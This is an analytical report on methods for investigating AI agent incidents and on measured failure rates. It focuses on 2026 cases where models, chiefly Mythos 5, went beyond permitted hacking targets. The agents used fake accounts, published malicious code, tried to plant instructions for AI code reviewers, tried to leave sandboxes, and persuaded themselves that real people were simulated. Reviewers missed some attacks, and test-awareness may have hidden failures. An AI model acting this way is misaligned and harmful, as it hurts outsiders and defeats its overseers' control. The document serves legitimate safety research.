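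For Mythos 5 the problem was much smaller, and the team checked that it didn't explain one of the stranger results. As the attack went on, Mythos 5 answered more and more often that the maintainer was simulated. That would have been reasonable if the invented tool replies had revealed the simulation. But the model considered whether its tool results were fake in only 9% of runs, and a grader that examined the tool results from 25 runs found net evidence in only one that the maintainer was part of the exercise. Anyone repeating the experiment on a new model would need to repeat this check too. It may fail more often in future, because statements about fabricated results became more common with each OpenAI model AISI tested, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra.

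### Sorting causes into categories

These difficulties don't affect an investigator who only needs to classify what happened. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts causes into three groups. System factors are properties the agent has wherever it works, including its training data, training method, standing instructions and the software that connects it to tools. Contextual factors are specific to the job, such as a vague task, a broken tool or a web page with hidden malicious instructions. Cognitive errors are the most immediate causes of the harm: the agent fails to notice something, misunderstands it, makes a poor decision, or carries out a good decision badly. Ezell and colleagues use these error terms to label visible behaviour and don't assume that an agent thinks like a person.

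The scheme fits most of AISI's incident easily. Open internet access and the difficulty of the task were contextual factors, and the standing instructions' advice not to give up when a first approach failed was a system factor. The cognitive error is harder to classify. From the transcript alone, it looks like a misunderstanding, because Mythos 5 called a real person simulated. AISI's restarts suggest the error was in the decision instead, since correcting the information left the attack rate unchanged. The scheme produced two candidate explanations, and choosing between them required an experiment.

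Ezell and colleagues describe the framework as a source of hypotheses and list the records needed to test each one. Reasoning traces help with all three groups of factors, while change logs for the model mainly help with system factors. To rebuild an incident, an investigator also needs the exact model version, its settings and sometimes the surrounding code. Developers often delete logs after a while, so an investigator who arrives late may have a list of possible causes but no way to narrow it down.

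The framework's own example shows the limits of public information. In 2025, researchers found that a malicious email could make Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant reveal confidential data. The framework identifies weak filtering as a system factor and the email as a contextual one. But nobody outside Microsoft can tell whether Copilot mistook the hidden command for a genuine request or recognised it and followed it anyway.

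Fault trees are older and more mathematical. The analyst puts the accident at the top and works down through the events that could produce it, joining them with "and" where all must happen and "or" where one is enough. Suppose an agent harms a stranger only if a test environment is accidentally online (1 run in 50), the agent attacks something outside the exercise (1 in 10) and the monitor misses it (1 in 5). Multiplying the three probabilities gives harm in 1 run in 2,500.

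The diagram would suit almost any test environment, but multiplying the probabilities assumes that the events are independent. They were not independent in Anthropic's Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning that accompanied the attack also led one of the company's monitors to classify the attack as harmless. If a monitor misses 9 in 10 attacks of that kind, the calculated probability becomes about 1 in 560. Engineers can often establish that two valves fail independently, but they have much less reason to assume that an AI monitor fails independently of the AI agent whose reasoning it reads.

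### Looking at the whole organisation

CAST, short for Causal Analysis based on System Theory, treats an accident as a failure of control. *Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Davison, 2025) applies its five steps to a case in which a health system used a model to choose patients for a programme of extra care. The developers had trained the model to predict insurance costs as a stand-in for medical need. Some groups use less care than they need, so the model underestimated their need, and the Black patients it enrolled were significantly sicker than the white patients.

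The analyst first records the loss, the hazard behind it and the rule that should have prevented it. In this case, the rule was that high-risk patients must get into the programme. The analyst then draws a diagram of who controls what and what information they get back. Here it connects administrators, engineers, the model, doctors and patients. For each of these, the analyst asks what it was responsible for, what it did and why. The administrators had approved a model whose workings they couldn't inspect, and the engineers had no better measure of need available.

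In the fourth step, investigators look for weaknesses in the structure as a whole. The main one was that the doctors, administrators and engineers all lacked information about how the model performed once it was in use. The last step is to recommend changes, such as predicting the number of active chronic conditions instead of costs. Walsh and colleagues also considered giving doctors the final say, but noted that this would help only if the doctors didn't share the model's bias.

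CAST's steps apply well to other AI systems, because every organisation that runs one has people who control it and information that does or doesn't reach them. At AISI, for example, feedback was missing because nobody was watching the runs live. But CAST also needs interviews and internal documents, because an agent's transcript contains almost nothing about who approved a test or who was supposed to be watching. These can be as hard to get as access to the model.

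HFACS, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, also covers more than the actions of the person closest to the accident. Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann developed it for aviation. It has four levels: unsafe acts, the conditions that led to them, poor supervision, and the influence of the wider organisation. Researchers have since adapted it for mining, railways, shipping and medicine.

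Different industries can use the same set of categories even if their accidents don't all have the same causes. Irshad and Walsh (2024), in *Identifying Human Errors and Error Mechanisms from Accident Reports*, applied one language-processing method to 3,826 aviation records and 2,979 railway records. They found 14 kinds of human error in aviation and nine on the railways, with only three in common. They judged that most of the rest could still inform the other industry if an expert reinterpreted them and set aside errors specific to one industry, such as forgetting the landing gear. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by using railway findings to predict aviation accidents.

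### Would two investigators agree?

A classification is of little use for comparing incidents if the result depends on who did it. Researchers test this by giving the same reports to several people, known as coders, and measuring how often they choose the same categories. Raw agreement can mislead because some of it happens by chance. Suppose two coders each blame the organisation in 80% of cases. Even if they chose those cases at random, they would agree 68% of the time, because 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If the coders actually agree on 76% of cases, kappa is (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.25, which is poor.

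The results for HFACS are mixed. Wiegmann and Shappell reported good agreement between coders of airline accidents. In 2010, Olsen and Shorrock tested an Australian military version on air traffic control incidents and found low agreement on both the detailed and the broad categories. Individual coders also didn't reliably match their own earlier choices. The version, incidents and coders all differed from those in the original studies, so this doesn't show that HFACS is unreliable everywhere, but it does show that good agreement in one setting doesn't guarantee good agreement in another.

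Ezell and colleagues report no such test of their scheme, and some disagreement between coders seems likely. They note that a badly specified reward could count as either a system or a contextual factor, and they accept this because their aim is to find something to fix. That is fine for a single investigation, but if a database counted incidents by category, the counts would depend on how coders tend to classify incidents as well as on what caused them.

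AI investigators have come close to a test of this kind once. Anthropic released *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) on the same day that AISI published its study of the Mythos 5 incident, and both cover the same runs. But the two teams had discussed their findings while they worked, so they were not independent coders.

### Finding what the method looks for

Two investigators can agree and still be wrong, because they may share a blind spot. In *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (2009), Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel examined eight accident investigation manuals and argued that each one's assumptions about how accidents happen steer investigators towards some causes and away from others.

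Their objection applies to several of the studies here. CAST has a step for finding missing feedback, and Walsh and colleagues found missing feedback. Irshad and Walsh wanted to identify the conditions behind each pilot's error, but the aviation reports often left these out, so they inferred that the pilot was under stress if a report described a sudden emergency. That was probably true in most cases, but the inference came from their assumptions about how errors happen, not from the report.

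The same objection applies to experiments, because investigators learn only about the edits they think to try. In Anthropic's Opus 4.7 incident, the researchers added a registration record showing that the target was an established business, and the model kept engaging with the target about as often as before. If they had stopped there, they might have concluded that evidence made no difference to the model. They also tried a notice saying that access was not permitted. The engagement rate then fell from about 69% to 23%, and nearly all of the remaining engagement was harmless reading.

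A published list of categories at least shows readers what the investigator was looking for, which is harder to see in an unstructured account. Ezell and colleagues suggest letting investigators add factors that aren't on the list. Using two methods with different assumptions also helps, because CAST would draw attention to the missing supervision at AISI and a restart experiment would not.

Experiments can also show that the investigator's explanation is wrong or incomplete. If Anthropic's July explanation had been complete, making the surroundings look more real should have reduced the attacks, but for Mythos 5 it didn't. Assigning causes to categories doesn't test an explanation in this way, because almost any incident will have something to enter under "organisational influences", whether or not it made a difference.

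### One method, several answers

A method is easier to reuse if it includes a check that shows when it has failed. AISI could exclude GPT-6 Astra because it had measured how often each model suspected it was in a simulation. A team that copied the restarts but not that measurement would have got a result for GPT-6 Astra that looked as sound as the others. For HFACS the check is coder agreement, and for resampling it is a neutral insertion. It also helps if researchers separate the general procedure from the material they wrote for one case, as AISI did by publishing its summary with every edit marked.

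Findings about one system may not apply to another, even if the same methods work on both. Anthropic ran the same kind of experiment on Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7, two models from one developer in tests built by one partner, and found different explanations for their behavior. Mythos 5 explained away evidence that its target was real, while Opus 4.7 accepted that evidence and held back only when it learned that it had no permission. A company that had read only the Opus 4.7 analysis might post notices forbidding access and overestimate how well they would work.

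When the researchers reminded Mythos 5 which systems were in scope, it stopped at once in 90% of replays if the reminder was the latest thing it had read, but in only 40% if the reminder came three turns earlier. The same pattern recurred in the other two incidents they studied in depth. To tell which results were general and which were specific to one model, they had to repeat the experiment on each model, and a company with a different model would have to do the same.

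## Do the measured failure rates hold for other models and settings?

Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%) in AISI's July tests. This is one of the few failure rates measured on the real internet, with real people. Simulated tests of the same model have since produced rates of 82%, 60% and 0%. All four figures can be correct, because the tests put the model in different situations and counted different things.

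### What nine runs out of 43 can support

Forty-three runs is a small sample, so the true rate could be some way from 21%. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If testers repeated the whole set of 43 runs many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The simplest textbook formula works badly for small counts and can even give a lower limit below zero. Wilson's method avoids this. With p as the observed rate, n as the number of runs and z = 1.96, the limits are:

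(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For nine runs in 43, this comes to (0.254 ± 0.130) / 1.089, or about 11% to 35%.

The interval reflects only chance variation within AISI's set-up. That set-up was one version of Mythos 5 on two practice networks, with an open internet connection, no classifiers and some faulty prompts. If AISI had run the test 430 times and seen 90 failures, the interval would narrow to between 17% and 25%, but it would be no better a guide to how Mythos 5 behaves in an accounts department.

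The interval is probably too narrow even as a measure of chance, because Wilson's method assumes independent runs and these were not independent. UK AISI found that one agent had left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used the accounts, so one bad run could make the next more likely to go wrong.

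The evidence for the other models is weaker still. GPT-5.6 Sol took unsanctioned actions in one of 35 runs, which gives an interval of 0.5% to 15% for its failure rate. The remaining five models took none in 44 runs combined. If AISI divided those runs evenly, each model had about nine, and a model with a true failure rate of 30% could plausibly have no failures in nine runs. The test therefore doesn't establish that those five models are safe.

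### Runs or actions

The rate also depends on whether you count actions or runs. AISI catalogued 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs, or about 0.16 per run, but 10 of the runs (8%) went wrong. The two rates differ because most of the actions came from one agent's sustained activity. For Mythos 5 alone, there were 17 actions in 43 runs, or about 0.4 per run, almost double the share of its runs that went wrong.

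Someone planning monitoring probably wants the share of runs with a harmful action. Someone estimating the amount of cleanup may prefer the number of harmful actions, but that number depends on how investigators divide up an episode. For example, creating a false account and using it to mislead someone could count as one action or two. Calculating a Wilson interval from actions would also be a mistake, because an agent that has already done one harmful thing is much more likely to do another.

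The nine runs were not all versions of the worst attack. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic examined the other eight and found that the model had repeatedly guessed at a password on the evaluation computer in six and had tried to plant instructions for AI code reviewers in five.

XenoSpectrum also reports a much higher rate for a different failure. In seven of the 10 Mythos 5 runs where faulty instructions prohibited the intended route to the solution, the model tried that route anyway (70%, interval 40% to 89%). These are not the same 10 runs that involved unsanctioned actions on the internet.

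### Eight models in 100 scenarios

AISI's simulated scenarios provide far more data. Each of the 100 scenarios included a hacking exercise with a permitted target, and AISI ran each one two to five times per model. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the main reason in the chain of thought when it did not.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
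|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

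The last column is important when applying these rates elsewhere. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored 0%, but GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it had met or expected obstacles, so its rate could rise in a setting with fewer of them. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that growing capability may partly explain why the attack rate of OpenAI's models rose from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra.

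A model that made no attacks in testing may still attack sometimes. Opus 5.5 made none in 300 runs, which gives an upper limit of about 1.3% on its attack rate. But those runs were three attempts at each of 100 scenarios, and repeated attempts at the same scenario tend to turn out alike. Treating them as only 100 independent runs would raise the limit to about 3.7%.

### Why other tests gave higher rates

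Anthropic ran its own version of a hacking exercise. In 150 runs, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action 82% of the time, Mythos 5.1 did so 33% of the time and Opus 5 did so 31% of the time. AISI's result for Mythos 5 was similar, but its figures for the two newer models were much lower, at 0.3% and 1%.

The tests differ in at least three ways: the scenario, the point at which the model starts and what counts as a failure.

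| Test | Scenario | Starting point | What counts as failure | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's live runs | Practice networks with real internet access | The beginning of the task | Any unsanctioned action on the live internet | 21% |
| AISI's scenarios | 100 simulated hacking exercises | After a summary of failed attempts | Trying to deliver malicious code to an outsider | 60% |
| Anthropic's exercise | A simulated exercise with no permitted solution | The beginning of the task | Any of several severely harmful actions | 82% |
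| AISI's restarts | The worst run of the original incident | Just before the malicious code was submitted | Carrying out, attempting or preparing an attack | 100% with all 16 edits |

Anthropic's definition of failure is broader than the one AISI used for its scenarios, because it includes faking an identity, deceiving a person and breaking into an outsider's system, as well as planting malicious code. This may account for much of the difference in failure rates for Opus 4.8. AISI recorded an attempted delivery in 8% of its runs but a fake identity in 27%, which is much closer to Anthropic's 39%. The broader definition probably accounts for less of the difference for Opus 5, because the rates AISI recorded at each stage of the attack were closer together for the other models.

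The scenario probably explains more of the measured failure rates. Anthropic's exercise had no solution within the permitted scope, so a model could succeed only by breaking the rules. Its AI auditor was also trying to draw out bad behaviour, which probably raised the rates. Anthropic doesn't know how often deployed models are given impossible tasks or unclear permissions.

Another of Anthropic's tests shows how much the scenario can matter. It imitated part of the Hugging Face attack, with the technical steps made easy so that the test would measure willingness rather than skill. None of the eight production models, including Mythos 5, attacked in any run. The only model that attacked, in 38% of runs, was a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to be more willing to reward hack, meaning to get a high score without doing the task as intended.

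### Starting in the middle of an attack

The results of AISI's restarts, which resumed the original incident from an edited summary, look even harder to reconcile with the scenario results. Across ten models, the attack continued in 42% of 2,250 runs. Opus 5.5 was the only model that never continued it. Mythos 5 continued in every run even with the most edits. If it did so in nearly all of its other runs too, the remaining eight models must have averaged about 40%. Those eight include Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and GPT-5.5, which had rates of 1% or less in the scenarios.

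The results fit together once the failure rate is split into two parts:

P(harm) = P(reaching the decision) × P(continuing once there)

The decision here is the point at which an agent has an attack on an outsider ready and must go ahead or stop. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model reaches this point in 2% of runs and goes ahead in half of those. Harm would then occur in 1% of runs that start from the beginning, but in 50% of runs restarted at the decision.

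GPT-5.5 could be a model of this kind. It attempted no deliveries in 500 scenario runs, which puts the upper limit on its rate of attempts at about 0.8%. If it continued 40% of the time once it reached the decision, it would reach the decision in at most about 2% of runs. The 40% is an average for eight models, not GPT-5.5's own rate, and AISI counted preparation as continuing, so this is only a rough check that the two results are compatible.

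The two parts carry over differently. How often a model reaches the decision depends heavily on its task and tools, so agents that do short, easy jobs may almost never reach it. The restarts matter more for a company whose agents pick up one another's unfinished work, because one agent could inherit an attack that another began. Something close to this happened in AISI's live runs, when later agents used accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

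A model's chance of continuing varies with the setting. In separate tests of whether models would sabotage AI safety research, UK AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview continued sabotage already under way in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. These rates are far below the 42% in the restarts, so what a model inherits must matter as well as its general tendency to carry on.

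For the same reason, it would be wrong to multiply a model's own chance of reaching the decision by its rate in AISI's restarts, which all began from Mythos 5's history.

### Does the ranking of models hold up better?

A buyer choosing between two models may not need exact failure rates if the ranking is reliable. Four models appear in both AISI's scenarios and Anthropic's hacking exercise. AISI's ranking, from worst to best, is Mythos 5, Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's ranking is the same except that it swaps the last two, which are only two percentage points apart in its exercise.

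With only four models, this apparently good agreement could be chance. The models can be ranked in 24 different orders, and four of those match AISI's at least as closely as Anthropic's does, so a random order would agree this well one time in six.

In the restarts, Mythos 5 continued most consistently and Opus 5.5 not at all, which supports the two ends of AISI's ranking. The restarts don't support the rest of the ranking very well, because GPT-5.5 tied with Opus 5.5 at 0% in the scenarios but frequently continued in the restarts.

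It is reasonable to conclude that Mythos 5 is unusually prone to this behaviour in hacking exercises, although the design of these tests may have contributed to its top ranking. Researchers built the tests to resemble things Mythos 5 had already done, and the restarts used its own transcript. A test modelled on another system's worst failure might have ranked that system first. But Mythos 5 also did worst in AISI's live runs, before anyone had built a test around it. It failed in nine of 43 runs, compared with one of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. If those runs had been independent, a gap this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time.

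The ranking does much worse when the type of work changes. Anthropic also tested eight models on software engineering, data engineering and maintaining computer systems. The models could complete these tasks only by probing or breaking out of their sandbox, the closed environment they worked in. Anthropic counted their concrete attempts to get out.

| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Tried to leave the sandbox in other work |
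|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |

Eight models make 28 pairs. In 14 of them, the model that did worse in the hacking exercise also did worse in the other work, and in the other 14 it did better. One test was therefore no better than a coin toss for guessing which of two models did better in the other. Some of the differences are small enough to be chance, but many aren't. Opus 4.6 did better than Mythos 5.1 in the hacking exercise, but Mythos 5.1 did much better in the other work.

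Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to try to leave its sandbox, but Sonnet 4.6 ranks higher in the company's own figures. Anthropic also says it has reservations about how precisely its tests rank the models, because the results depend on details of the automated auditor. The figures support those reservations, since Mythos 5 was at or near the top in both tests but the rest of the order mostly changed.

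### Are the newer models better behaved?

The models Anthropic released after Mythos 5 did better than it in every test that produced any failures. But UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that, in testing before its release, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than OpenAI's two earlier models. So a later release date is not in itself a reason to expect a lower failure rate.

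Anthropic's newer models may have behaved better because of evaluation awareness. If they held back because they suspected a test, their failure rates would be higher in real work. Järviniemi and colleagues found that these models suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5 did, so they can't confidently say that the models have improved. After reading some of the restarts, they thought this suspicion might partly explain Opus 5.5's clean record there.

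Anthropic thinks better training is at least part of the answer. It built 12 scenarios designed to bring out biased reasoning, in which a model argues its way to a convenient conclusion, and ran each five times per model. A grader scored the reasoning from 1 (best) to 10. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, Opus 5 about 1.7, and Mythos 5.1 about 1.6. Opus 5's average fell from about 4.4 early in its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Anthropic also found that adding more alignment training reduced the score.

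Anthropic had not been tracking biased reasoning closely when it trained these models, so it can't simply have trained them to pass this test. But the decline was not steady, since the earlier Mythos Preview averaged about 2.4, a better score than Mythos 5. A more serious problem is that these scenarios were also simulations, so a model that had become better at spotting tests could have scored lower without becoming any safer.

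Opus 5's lower attack rates could be explained without any improvement if it suspected a test often enough. To estimate how often, we can assume that it never attacks when it suspects a test and otherwise behaves exactly like Mythos 5. In Anthropic's hacking exercise, the rate fell from 82% to 31%, so Opus 5 would have to suspect a test in about 62% of runs, because 0.82 × (1 − 0.62) = 0.31. In AISI's scenarios, the rate fell from 60% to 1%, so it would have to suspect a test in about 98% of runs.

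There is some evidence on how common such suspicion is, but it comes from different tests. The blogger cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) discusses figures from the system card for Mythos 5.2, which reports the model's safety test results. Anthropic's investigators used interpretability tools to look for cases where a model internally treated its situation as a test and let this affect a choice. They found this in 32% of audit transcripts for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2.

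If the 32% applied to the hacking tests, suspicion would have lowered Opus 5's rate from 82% to about 56% in Anthropic's exercise, and from 60% to about 41% in AISI's scenarios. The actual rates were far lower, which suggests some real improvement, but the evidence is weak. AISI's scenarios may have been easier to recognise as tests, and a model may become suspicious just as it is about to do something harmful, when suspicion has the most effect.

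cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic reports how often awareness occurs but gives little or no estimate of how much it changes behaviour, or in which direction. Without that, nobody can correct the published rates properly. For now, someone planning to use Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1 should probably expect it to behave better than Mythos 5 in similar conditions, but shouldn't rely on a rate as low as 1% or 0.3%.

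### Adjusting a rate for different work

Suppose a company wants to use Mythos 5 for office work and has only AISI's live figure of 21%. It can reweight that figure by type of task, as economists reweight results by group of people. The obvious two types are blocked tasks, which the agent can't finish as instructed, and workable tasks.

Faulty instructions affected 10 of AISI's 43 Mythos 5 runs. Suppose that six of the nine runs with unsanctioned actions were among those 10 and the other three were among the remaining 33, and that 2% of the company's tasks are blocked. The split and the 2% are invented for illustration.

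| | Share of AISI's runs | Failure rate (invented) | Share of the company's tasks (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked tasks | 23% | 60% | 2% |
| Workable tasks | 77% | 9.1% | 98% |
| Overall failure rate | 21% | | 10.1% |

The new estimate is 0.02 × 60% + 0.98 × 9.1%, or about 10.1%. Almost all of it comes from the workable tasks, whose 9.1% failure rate is the least believable part of the estimate. That rate was measured in exercises where the agent's job was to break into something and there were no classifiers to stop it. It is also based on three failures in 33 runs, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 3% to 24%.

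An agent reconciling invoices with its safeguards on has much less reason to attack anyone. If the company instead assumes a failure rate of 0.1% for workable tasks, also an invented figure, the estimate drops to 1.3%, and more than 90% of that comes from the blocked tasks.

The 60% for blocked tasks is also uncertain, but there is some relevant evidence from outside hacking. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5 on other technical tasks that were impossible to complete inside the sandbox, it tried to leave in 59% of tests. Trying to leave a sandbox is a milder failure than attacking a stranger, so the company might treat 60% as a cautious figure for serious harm.

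The largest remaining uncertainty is then the share of tasks that are blocked. The estimate would be about 0.2% if one task in 500 were blocked, and about 6% if one in ten were. AISI's data can't narrow that range, but the company can by counting how often its own records show that a file was missing, a permission had lapsed or the instructions made the task impossible.

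## Does the explanation of the failure apply to other systems?

Counting blocked tasks helps a company only if blocked tasks help cause agents to do harm. That claim is part of the explanation of the failure, which can be wrong even about the incident it describes. For example, Anthropic published two explanations of the same three incidents within six weeks, and the second withdrew much of the first.

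### How Anthropic changed its explanation

In July, Anthropic judged its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software around a model. AISI (2026) defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended, including whether it keeps to the limits people set. On Anthropic's account, the main fault was the open internet connection. The prompts had ruled out internet access, so a model that encountered a real company had some reason to treat it as part of the exercise.

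By August, Anthropic no longer thought that the incidents were "operational issues alone". In September, it described two faults in the models themselves. One was biased reasoning, which here meant reading evidence selectively to justify what the model was already doing. The other was recklessness, which meant continuing a task even when this could cause harm.

Some of the evidence came from experiments in which fresh copies of Mythos 5 judged most of the tool results to be real, and in which more realistic surroundings hardly changed what the model did. Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to publishing the malicious package, it acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of answers. The figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the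 package, around action 1,400, even though most of the evidence it received in between indicated that its actions could affect real systems. The figure rose back to about 40% after the software replaced the older part of the transcript with a summary for the second time, which suggests that the model's own accumulated reasoning had kept it low.

When the model admitted some chance of real harm, the researchers also asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases it withdrew the admission and insisted that everything was simulated. It stopped or narrowed its plans in only 7%. In one exchange it first put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered this to between 1% and 2% when challenged, although it had learned nothing new about the target.

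These results make a simple honest mistake unlikely, but they don't show that the model was lying. Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware that its reasoning was misleading. The July explanation was partly right, since a flat statement that the target was on the public internet did stop the original plan. But it didn't explain why weaker evidence had so little effect.

AISI had been more careful about the same model, so it had less to retract. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* quotes AISI as writing in August that it could not yet be certain how far the agent believed it was in a fictional test.

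Anthropic also reported in July that the newest of the three models had stopped once it recognised a real company. Anthropic said this was consistent with more advanced models responding better, but it wanted more tests. The September replays considerably weakened the case for this. The same model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. When other models continued from the same point, Mythos 5.1 stopped in about 14% of replays, while Opus 5, also a recent model, never did.

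A model that rarely stops within ten actions may still stop later. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would stop within 400 actions about 90% of the time, because 1 − 0.945⁴⁰ ≈ 0.90. If its decisions depend heavily on one another, it might continue indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth, but 400 more actions would give the model plenty of time to do damage.

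### One misconfiguration, four lines of reasoning

Anthropic's four incidents are useful to compare because much of the setting was the same. One partner built all the test environments, every prompt wrongly ruled out internet access, and no prompt listed the systems in scope. The tasks differed, so this was not a controlled experiment, but the incidents show how much the reasoning can vary in similar settings.

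The internal research model spent roughly 50,000 tokens and ran tests to determine whether its environment was real, then wrongly concluded that it was inside a replica of the whole internet. It read 31% of the evidence from this period as real, while a separate copy that saw the same items one at a time read 66% as real. Unlike Mythos 5, it readily admitted the bias, at least partly, whenever the researchers asked.

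Opus 4.7, by contrast, said in 89% of its answers that the company was real, but it assumed that the organisers had arranged for the company to take part. The model questioned who owned the system, or whether it had permission to access it, in only 1.5% of replays.

The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally broke its own target and tried to give up. The command for ending the task didn't work because of another misconfiguration, and the model tried to give up seven more times. It treated the machines it found as part of the exercise, but never called its surroundings simulated.

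| Model | How it explained the target | What stopped the attack in replays |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Part of a simulated internet | A flat statement that the target was live, though it sometimes looked for a simulated route instead |
| Internal research model | Other competitors' targets, inside a replica | Reasoning that opened by calling the situation real |
| Opus 4.7 | A real company that had agreed to take part | A forceful note prohibiting access |
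| Early Opus 4.6 | Machines set up for the exercise | Anthropic ran no replays |

The explanation "the model attacked because it thought it was in a simulation" therefore doesn't cover even these four incidents, all from one developer. All four do fit a broader explanation, that each model found some reason to treat its target as acceptable to attack. The prompts may be partly to blame, since they set no limits on where to look. But this kind of failure can happen without vague prompts. AISI's simulated scenarios named a permitted target, and Mythos 5 still tried to deliver malicious code to outsiders in most runs.

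Being unable to quit seems to have mattered too. Anthropic replayed the internal model's run with new instructions that let it end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. The model quit within four turns every time when the replay began at the point where its target went down. When the replay began later, while the model was working out whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns only 40% of the time.

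### "Motivated reasoning" in AISI's incident

Järviniemi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about an incident in which the internet connection was deliberate. They call the behaviour "motivated reasoning", meaning that Mythos 5 reasoned towards whatever conclusion would make its current approach acceptable. They think the motive was probably just to finish the task.

They give two main reasons. Less capable Anthropic models produced fewer bad arguments, so a lack of ability can't explain why Mythos 5 produced so many. And every clearly invalid argument they found supported the same conclusion, that the project's maintainer was simulated. In about a third of its answers, for example, Mythos 5 argued that an exercise must be solvable, so its designers would have provided this route. This argument assumes what it is supposed to prove, that attacking the maintainer was part of the exercise.

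The one-sidedness of the bad arguments is weaker evidence than it looks, because a bad argument is much easier to overlook when its conclusion is true. The maintainer was real, so anyone collecting bad arguments will mostly find ones for the false conclusion that the maintainer was not.

A rival explanation is that Anthropic's models may lean towards "this is simulated" whenever they are unsure, because, as Anthropic points out, many of their training environments really are simulations. Some of Mythos 5's arguments fit this well. In both AISI's incident and Anthropic's, it took the date, 2026, as a sign that its surroundings were staged. But a general leaning can't fully explain the failure, because the fresh copies of Mythos 5 had the same training and still called most of the tool results real. A good test would be to give the model a task it could finish only if its surroundings were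 real. The model would then argue that they were real if motivated reasoning was the cause, but would still say "simulated" if the cause was a general leaning.

Neither explanation covers the attacks in which the model never considered harm. In AISI's restarts, between 11% and 57% of attacking runs, depending on the model, contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. A chain of thought can leave things out, so models may have considered harm in more runs than this. Still, many of these runs contain no visible attempt to justify anything, so recklessness describes them better than self-persuasion.

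### Why models held back

In the runs of AISI's scenarios where models didn't attack, five of the eight models held back mainly because an attack would be harmful or out of scope, while Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical barriers. In one run, Mythos 5 dropped its plan after failing to set up the accounts it needed. In another, Opus 5 called a similar plan categorically out of scope and declined to carry it out.

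Both groups include models from Anthropic and from OpenAI, so the developer is a poor guide to which explanation fits a model. A model's reasons for holding back also don't closely match how often it attacked. GPT-6 Astra mostly cited scope or harm when it held back, yet it attacked in about a third of its runs. GPT-5.5 mostly cited barriers and never attempted a delivery.

Järviniemi and colleagues call these results indicative, because many transcripts mixed both kinds of reason. If the results are roughly right, two models with the same clean record can need different explanations. A model that stops because it meets obstacles will stop elsewhere only if it meets obstacles there too. A model that stops because a target is out of scope will stop elsewhere only if someone has made the scope clear.

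### Five levels of explanation

People who disagree about why an incident happened are often answering different questions. Suppose a delivery van skids off a road. The trigger is a patch of ice, and worn tyres are an enabling condition, or support factor. The driver tends to drive too fast, perhaps because of how he learned to drive, and his employer pays by the parcel. All five explanations can be true, but each applies to a different set of other vans.

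The three main cases from 2026 can be compared in the same way.

| Level | Anthropic's four incidents | AISI's incident | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A connection left open by mistake | A connection opened on purpose | Agents got past a barrier |
| Enabling conditions | An instruction to attack, safeguards off, and in three incidents a target that was broken or yielded nothing | An instruction to attack, safeguards off, a hard task, and faulty prompts in some runs | An instruction to attack, safeguards off, tasks that looked impossible, and a shared message board |
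| Behavioural tendency | Persistence, with biased reasoning clearest in two models | Persistence and biased reasoning | Persistence, often while recognising that the attack was outside the task |
| Training cause | No single root cause found | A hypothesis | Partly redacted |
| Organisational cause | Reliance on one layer of defence | No live monitoring | Reviewer of agents' actions switched off |

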